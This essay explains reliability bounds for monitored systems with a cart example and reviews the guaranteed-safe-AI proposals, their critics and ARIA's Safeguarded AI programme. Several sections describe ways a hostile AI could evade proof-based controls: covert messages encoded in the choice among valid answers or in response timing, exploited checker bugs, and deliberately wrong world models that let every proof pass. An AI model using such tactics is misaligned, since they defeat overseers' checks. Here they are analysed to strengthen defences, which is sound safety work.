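*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) turns that claim into a bound on the failure probability. The work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. It runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The second system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

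Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect", where perfect means that it will never fail on a demand because of a design fault. Their definition excludes failures caused by worn or broken hardware, which engineers have to account for separately.

For the cart, a demand is an approach to the wall. The main channel is the learned policy, and the monitor is a short program that compares the gap with the stopping distance and brakes if necessary. Let p_A be the probability that the policy fails to brake in time on a random approach, and p_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The bound follows in four steps:

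1. The cart hits the wall only if the policy and the monitor both fail.
2. The monitor can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of a collision is therefore at most P(policy fails and monitor is imperfect).
3. This equals P(policy fails, given that the monitor is imperfect) × p_B.
4. Whether the monitor is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every approach. Once p_A is known, this fact gives no further information about whether the policy will fail on a particular random approach, so the first factor is simply p_A.

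Therefore

P(collision on a random approach) ≤ p_A × p_B

If the policy fails on one approach in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

Hard inputs don't invalidate this multiplication, because step 2 already counts an imperfect monitor as failing whenever the policy does, even if the monitor would catch most of the policy's mistakes.

The result of 10⁻⁵ is an average over two different cases. Suppose a fleet of carts with the same monitor makes a million approaches. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and there are no collisions, and a 1% chance that it is imperfect and there are as many as 1,000, so the average is at most ten. A fleet known to crash at a rate of once in 100,000 approaches would also average ten collisions, but it would almost certainly have at least one. The possibly perfect monitor is therefore much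 better for someone who wants no collisions at all, although if it has a fault, all the carts may share it.

The failure bound per hour is the bound per demand multiplied by the number of demands per hour. If demands come once in 10,000 hours, a bound of 10⁻⁵ per demand meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a cart that approaches a wall ten times an hour, the same bound gives 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 100,000 times the target.

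### Where the two probabilities come from

Testing can put an upper bound on p_A. About 3,000 random approaches without a failure give 95% confidence that p_A is below 10⁻³, provided that the monitor is off or the testers count its interventions as failures. Testers must repeat the test after retraining. A policy that learned to drive with the monitor on may depend on it. Then p_A could be close to 1, and the monitor would have to provide nearly all the assurance.

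The value of p_B is a judgment. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly analysed monitor, but they admit that nobody has experience in estimating them. Building confidence from a track record takes many successes. According to a standard formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, someone who starts with no opinion and has seen a method succeed n times out of n should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. To reach 99%, a team would need 98 earlier monitors, all perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops ways to use the operating experience of earlier, similar systems.

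A proof about the monitor should reduce p_B, but not to zero. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish perfection from having a valid proof because the specification behind the proof may be wrong. People have also found bugs around and beneath verified programs. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, which would be the most useful evidence for p_B.

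The method also needs a monitor that is plausibly perfect. A monitor that only compares two distances qualifies. A monitor for harmful advice would have to be a large learned model, which will certainly make some mistakes and may well fail on the same hard cases as the system it monitors.

### Shared mistakes and hostile demands

The policy and the monitor can fail for the same reason. If both rely on the same faulty distance sensor, or if their designers both assumed brakes of 1 m/s² and the floor is wet, the monitor adds no protection. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for the probability of such a shared fault, and assume that the system always fails if there is one:

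P(failure on a random demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

British nuclear regulators recommend claiming a probability no lower than 10⁻⁵ for faults of this kind. With that value, the bound in the example doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would hardly help, because even if p_A and p_B were both 10⁻⁴, making their product 10⁻⁸, the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. If there is one chance in 1,000 that everyone misjudged the brakes, the total is at least 10⁻³, and the monitor's proof makes almost no difference.

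Shared mistakes have caused emergencies. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge of moving the fuel could not send commands, but it stayed in charge because the system had judged it the healthier of two. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The same mistaken judgment that a fuel computer was healthy therefore disabled both the control system and its monitor.

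A monitor can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. In 1997 the pilots of an Airbus A300 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor was specified to trigger a reset when roll rates exceeded 40 degrees per second, on the assumption that such readings meant a faulty data link, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. A false alarm only makes a cart stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its monitor also needs a low probability of acting wrongly.

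The bound for random demands does not hold if an adversary chooses them. An attacker who finds one situation in which the policy fails can recreate it every time, so p_A becomes 1. Without shared faults, the bound is then p_B, or 1% in the example, meaning there is at most a 1% chance that any situation lets the attacker crash the cart at will. The 3,000 clean approaches do not affect this figure. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that an adversary may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the people who tested the system. An attacker would also look for shared faults that rarely matter in normal use, so C may have to be larger.

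### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the evidence for an AI system's safety without assigning the system a failure probability. They use separate scales for the world model, the specification and the verifier, and rank the levels on each scale by how much safety they would provide if achieved.

| Component | Some lower levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics; 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
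| Specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 5: rules composed by AI from parts that people have audited; 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: informal tests; 4: automatic searches for failures | 8: a search that covers a known share of cases in a given time; 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

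They think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. For formal proofs, they think level 9 is enough, because a small program can check the proofs.

The cart has a world model at level 3, a specification at level 3 and a verifier at level 9. A higher level isn't always a better goal. The ACAS Xu property is at level 5 for the world model because it concerns only the network's outputs, but for the same reason it doesn't rule out a collision. No moving cart can be guaranteed to avoid the wall in every possible world, because in some worlds its brakes don't work.

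Even a complete account of physics at level 4 would leave gaps, such as whether a molecule is toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues use this example because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that the laws of physics alone don't determine. Nobody is close to a specification at level 7. The levels can also differ within one system, which might have a strong model of its sensors and a weak one of the people around it.

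None of these levels corresponds to a particular failure rate. A verifier at level 9 might prove only that the probability of failure is at most 10%. Even a proof that the probability is zero applies only within the world model. To derive a real rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour from such a proof, engineers would need to know how often the model is wrong. The cart makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so if any departure from the model might cause a crash, the probability of a departure at each decision must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming this only by observing decisions without a departure would again take about 340,000 years.

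Moving the uncertainty from the network to the brakes still helps. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can make a physical part stronger than necessary and test it under more stress than it will meet in service. If brakes designed for a 50 kg cart reliably stop a 100 kg one, that is good evidence of a safety margin. Software seldom has a comparable scale of stress, because its failures usually depend on particular combinations of inputs.

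## Whether a proof can bind as physics does

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs to limit AI systems as firmly as the laws of physics do, including systems far more intelligent than any person. Their argument doesn't require anyone to predict what such a system will do. It rests on four premises:

1. No intelligence, however great, can do what is provably impossible.
2. People can build hardware that runs only code carrying a proof that it complies with a specification.
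3. The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
4. The model behind the proof is true of the world.

If all four premises are true, no AI system on that hardware can cause the harm. If the premises about hardware, specification and model each have a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 3%, whether or not the errors are independent. But with many machines and specifications, an adversary can search for a case where a premise fails.

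### Hardware that requires a proof

The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets a formal specification, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Provably compliant hardware is hardware that can be proved to meet a specification, such as a lock that opens only for the right key or a graphics chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware checks before it allows an action. The name comes from blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction automatically when certain conditions hold. A meta-contract determines how people may change a contract, for example by a vote.

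The delivery cart's motor could work under a provable contract. To drive at 2 m/s with 3 m left, the policy would have to submit a proof that the cart can still stop, which is the single line 3 > 0.2 + 2. A chip in the motor would check this line before releasing the current. The policy could be a network that nobody understands, because the chip checks only the command and its proof.

The argument is strongest where it relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking a proof can take time merely proportional to its length. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line Python checker for the proof language Metamath. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof, because even a hostile AI system, though it can decline to supply one, can't supply a valid proof of something that doesn't follow from the axioms. People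 could therefore let systems they don't trust write both the program and its proof, as long as those systems don't write the checker.

Training and testing offer no similar guarantee. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes harm less likely but doesn't rule it out, and an adversary will look for requests that still work.

The proposal also relies on several checks. If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to release a deadly virus, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones that would spread the virus would each need a proof of safety before they did anything. One faulty check wouldn't be enough to allow an attack, unless the same mistake affected every check.

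For a program on such a chip, the rule would work much like a law of nature. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even if our universe were a computer simulation, we still couldn't travel faster than light. But the people who want protection are outside the computer, and the chip is a physical barrier whose parts can fail. Even a program inside the computer may be able to break the rule, since Rowhammer attacks flip bits in memory that the attacking program has no permission to write.

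### Attacks that leave the theorem alone

No intelligence can do what is provably impossible, so a capable adversary would instead look for a harmful action that the specification allows, or for a bug in the proof checker, like the bugs that let people prove contradictions in Rocq and Lean in 2026.

An AI system could also hide information in a correct answer. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification. By choosing among them, the system can encode 10 bits, perhaps as a message to another AI system, and its proof will be valid whichever schedule it picks. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, suggests requiring the system to prove also that its solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one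 bit.

A designer could make the solution unique by asking for the cheapest schedule and breaking ties alphabetically. But proving that no cheaper schedule exists may be much harder than proving that a schedule is acceptable. Ammann would therefore also accept a limit on how much information the choice of schedule can carry. A commenter on her post noticed that the system could also send a message through the time it takes to answer. A proof of uniqueness covers only the answer, so preventing this requires the hardware to release every answer at fixed times.

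### The machine in the proof and the machine in the room

Parts of the proposed hardware exist. Apple and Intel make chips with a protected area for secret keys, and some devices erase their keys when a sensor detects tampering. But Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection as an unsolved problem. They would like a proof that a device detects every physically possible attack, including those that use heat, magnetic fields or radiation. A device that destroys its keys or itself at the first sign of tampering also gives attackers an easy way to disable it.

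Andrew Dickson, one of the two critics Ammann mainly answers, asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Checking every transistor would mean taking the machine apart, and giving inspectors that much access would create new security risks. A customer who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Dickson concludes that a guarantee about a machine in use is worth little without intensive and continuous physical inspection.

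Ammann replies that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has altered it since, though she agrees that people must also be able to trust the hardware. This answers only part of the objection, because a signature can show that a chip is running the approved file but not that the factory built the chip as its designers intended.

Conservation of energy also applies to every computer, whereas a proof-checking chip affects only the computers that have one. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore oblige all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to adopt the scheme. That is most practical if dangerous AI needs huge data centres, which governments can find and regulate. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro worries that models small enough for a phone may soon be able to cause harm. An ordinary phone would run such a model without requiring any proof. A provable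 contract could still protect the synthesiser or power station that the model tried to misuse, so protecting the targets seems more realistic than controlling every computer.

### Large networks behind a gatekeeper

The other critic is Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verifiers. He adds that verifiers' conclusions are irrelevant if they treat the model's rounded numbers as real numbers.

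Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, but say that nobody has to verify the model. Instead, a gatekeeper, a checker between the AI system and the world, examines each proposed solution and its proof, as the chip in the cart's motor does. The check therefore doesn't depend on the model's size.

Tegmark and Omohundro's original plan was more ambitious. They expected that most powerful deployed systems would not be neural networks. A network would learn a skill, and AI systems would then translate what it had learned into ordinary code with a proof. They expected no loss of performance, because they think networks are better for learning skills but not for running them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and the evidence so far favours him. Tables can replace the small ACAS Xu networks, and language models have translated a network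 that was effectively a program back into code, but this is far from translating a leading language model.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that an AI system that serves only as a tool won't stay one, because someone can turn it into an agent with a simple loop that asks it for the best next action, has a robot carry out the answer and asks again. Omohundro would have powerful systems accept only formally stated problems and return only solutions with proofs. A loop around such a system is safe if each proof also guarantees that the next step can be safe, as with the cart. But the system could do only work that people can specify formally. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work that is, and nobody in the discussion offered a figure.

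### DNA that is safe and DNA that is on a list

Whether a specification captures the harm depends largely on how much harm it is meant to cover. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would produce only molecules that are "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dickson compares the task with a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which had two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to show all its effects.

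Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, never a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The synthesiser would print only sequences on the board's list. The critics' reading was reasonable given the paper's wording, but the narrower proposal is much easier to defend. A list of permitted sequences is also stricter than a list of known pathogens, because it blocks dangerous sequences nobody has discovered yet. It also blocks harmless new ones, so a laboratory that designs new proteins would have to wait for the board's approval each time.

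Ammann proposes an intermediate approach for viruses. Software would model how every protein that a virus can make interacts with every protein on the surface of human cells, simulating only a tiny patch of the cell's membrane for each pair. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. The test would also block some useful gene therapies, since these have to enter cells too.

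This simplifies the problem, but the software must never miss a possible route into a cell, and good average predictions don't guarantee that. Dickson also points out that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, which a test for viral entry doesn't cover. Ammann herself says that the full scheme, which includes storing antibodies against each possible threat, is beyond current capabilities.

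### A cart on a wet floor

Three of Dickson's objections concern the model:

- Proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but nobody proved that it would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. Removing every software failure would then reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.
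- The most serious threats from AI involve bodies, minds and societies, which are too complex to model.
- Even a good model needs data about the starting conditions. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much.

Ammann answers that a model can be inexact and incomplete as long as it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it may allow outcomes that can't happen but must allow every outcome that can. For example, a model might include only the constraint that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, which can be true even if the model can't predict the temperature at any particular moment.

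The cart shows what this achieves and what it costs. Its shield assumes braking of 1 m/s² and allows 2 m/s until the gap is 2.2 m. Suppose that a wet floor halves the braking power to 0.5 m/s². The cart covers 0.2 m before the next decision, which leaves 2 m, and its speed at the wall is

√(2² − 2 × 0.5 × 2) = √2 ≈ 1.4 m/s

If the shield instead assumes only that the braking power is at least b, the gap at speed v must exceed

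0.1v + v²/2b

| Lowest braking power assumed (m/s²) | Gap required at 2 m/s | Highest speed allowed 3 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.2 m | 2.0 m/s |
| 0.5 | 4.2 m | about 1.7 m/s |
| 0.4 | 5.2 m | about 1.5 m/s |
| 0.1 | 20.2 m | about 0.8 m/s |
| 0 | No gap is enough | 0 |

With an assumed minimum of 0.4 m/s², the shield requires 5.2 m. If the cart then brakes fully on the wet floor, it needs 4.2 m and stops 1 m short of the wall. The proof also covers the dry floor and everything in between, so nobody has to measure the floor each day. But the shield also blocks speeds that would have been safe on a dry floor.

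Over-approximation handles missing data in the same way. If the distance sensor may be wrong by 5 cm, the shield subtracts 5 cm from each reading. Dickson's objection about starting conditions therefore doesn't apply to the cart, but it does apply to systems in which tiny differences grow quickly, because the range of possible states soon becomes too wide to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaotic behaviour.

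Someone still has to choose the lower limit of 0.4 m/s² for the braking power. A lower limit is easier to find than the exact value, but it can also be wrong. If spilled oil reduces the braking power to 0.3 m/s², the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s despite the wider gap. Which assumption is cautious also depends on the property being proved. A second cart following close behind is in danger if the first one brakes hard, so a model that covers both carts has to allow strong braking as well as weak.

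Ammann cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which trained in simulation, as evidence that simple models can be good enough. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and adding three springs to the simulation was enough for the robot to beat most people. But as she says, that model has no proven limit on its error. A guarantee requires a model that is never wrong about anything that matters for safety.

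### People and open networks

The shield can over-approximate people's movements too. Suppose someone may walk towards the cart at up to 2 m/s. The cart needs up to 2.1 s to react and stop on a dry floor, and the person can cover 4.2 m in that time, so the shield has to require 6.4 m instead of 2.2 m. The person can still walk into the cart after it stops, so the shield can guarantee only that the cart isn't moving if they touch.

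There is no similar limit on what people may do after they read a message. If the model allows every possible reaction, the only safe output is silence. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggested assuming that people can safely read any message below a certain number of bits, then restricting the AI system to that total. Nobody knows the right number, and even a single bit can kill someone if it is the wrong answer to whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

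Ammann doesn't expect the approach to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended to specify. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their actions average out. For example, if each of a million households has a 1% chance of running a kettle at a given moment, and they decide independently, the number of kettles running will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. An electricity grid can be designed for that. But the range no longer holds if a television programme ends and many households make tea, or if an AI system persuades many people to act at once.

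Open computer networks pose the same problem as readers, since no one can guarantee that a program won't harm unknown servers unless it sends them nothing. Limiting the program to servers whose owners have proved them safe would help, but the network would no longer be open.

A sceptical commenter who had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was developed complained that advocates argue the approach is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains, but argue it is important by saying that advanced AI in general needs rigorous guarantees. The complaint is fair, since many of the worst risks lie outside those domains. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow guarantees can add up. If power grids, water supplies and widely used software were much harder to attack, a hostile AI system could do less damage, even if nobody could prove anything about the system itself.

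### Short horizons and warning signs

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to be approximate and to hold only for short periods. Ammann thinks short periods may be enough, because an AI system could run for a fixed time and then shut down unless a new proof was ready. She also describes a version of the Simplex design that checks only whether the backup controller could still take over safely after the next couple of steps. The cart's shield similarly checks just one decision ahead, yet it keeps the cart safe for as long as it runs.

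This requires a safe state to fall back on. A cart can stop, but nobody can take back a message someone has read or a virus that has left the laboratory. For harms like these, the proof has to cover the whole time the harm takes to develop.

Another fallback is to monitor whether observations still fit the model, and to switch the system to more cautious behaviour if they don't. As with the cart's weak brakes, this helps only if a wrong assumption is detected before it becomes dangerous, and an adversary who understood the monitor would try to prevent that.

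These guarantees depend on assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. The sceptical commenter, who called monitoring an excellent idea, therefore went too far in saying it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". But the remark does point to a difference from physical law, since nobody fits a sensor to the cart to check that energy is still conserved. Another commenter, who works on the approach, agreed that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for what amounts to several imperfect layers of protection.

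### The price of a proof since 2024

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help to find proofs, but predicted that it would give little help with models and specifications until superintelligence arrived, which would be too late. Two years later, his prediction looks wrong for software but, so far, right for much else.

Proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. According to *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years. The call also cites a 2025 test in which general-purpose language models were given only a specification and had to write a program that provably met it. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. By autumn 2026, AI agents had written millions of lines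 of proof about the machine code of libraries that people use.

Models of software have also improved. Agents that can read a whole code base now describe its behaviour accurately enough to find real bugs. A program's instructions have exact meanings for a model to match. Models of the human body and of people's reactions to a message have not improved comparably. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, also writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system is still hard.

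Trust is another reason why proofs have advanced faster than models. A checker can verify a proof from any source, but it can't verify that a model is true of the world. If a hostile AI system modeled the warehouse floor, it could give the minimum braking power as 0.4 m/s² and deliberately ignore the oil that lowers it to 0.3. Every proof based on this model would pass the checker, but the cart would still crash. This is why Ammann wants people to audit every model, with AI systems only assisting them. The most convincing part of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument is that it doesn't matter who writes a proof, but this doesn't extend to the model or the specification.

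It is harder to judge whether the help has come in time, because attacks have become easier too. According to the same ARIA call, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Proofs became easy to produce soon enough to help defend software, but not before AI systems could attack it.

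### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it, and Ammann now directs it. The programme originally aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

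In April 2025, nine teams received ARIA funding to develop guarantees for such industries, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA then cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI systems for this purpose, because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems, though existing projects could finish.

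Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient partly because an international agreement to put gatekeepers around powerful AI in time has become less likely. The programme's main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events have disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Both changes weaken the case for universal proof-checking hardware, which would need wide agreement and can't control models that anyone can run elsewhere, but not the case for protecting particular targets.

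The programme's theory teams are working on the premise that a model can be true of the world. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes their goal as languages that can "soundly over approximate" a wide range of applications. The languages have to handle chance, continuous motion and uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Such languages would help engineers state and combine assumptions, such as a minimum braking power, but the engineers would still have to find out whether those assumptions were true.

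Among the physical applications, ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This work is useful preparation, but it does not yet demonstrate an AI system running a supply chain under a proven limit.

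The current focus is cybersecurity, where the models are most exact. ARIA argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage over attacks that work only by sending data to a machine, because a proof can cover everything the machine might do in response. Its best evidence comes from HACMS, an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. Expert attackers failed to break the programme's verified flight-control software, including software for a helicopter that can carry a crew. The argument does not apply to deceptive emails, badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, so stopping all of them would still leave most of that cost.

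Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million, with targets ranging from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. As of early December 2026, ARIA had announced no results from them. The strongest evidence that AI can produce proofs for widely used software therefore comes from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The programme has also not yet demonstrated a physical machine whose AI stays within a guaranteed limit in service.

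The projects work in eight-week cycles. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team that could watch all their work spends a week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results. ARIA pays for these attacks because a specification may be incomplete, a description of possible attackers may leave some out, and a trusted part may fail in use. If the attackers get past a component with a valid proof, they have probably found a mistake in one of these, all of which the proof assumes are correct.
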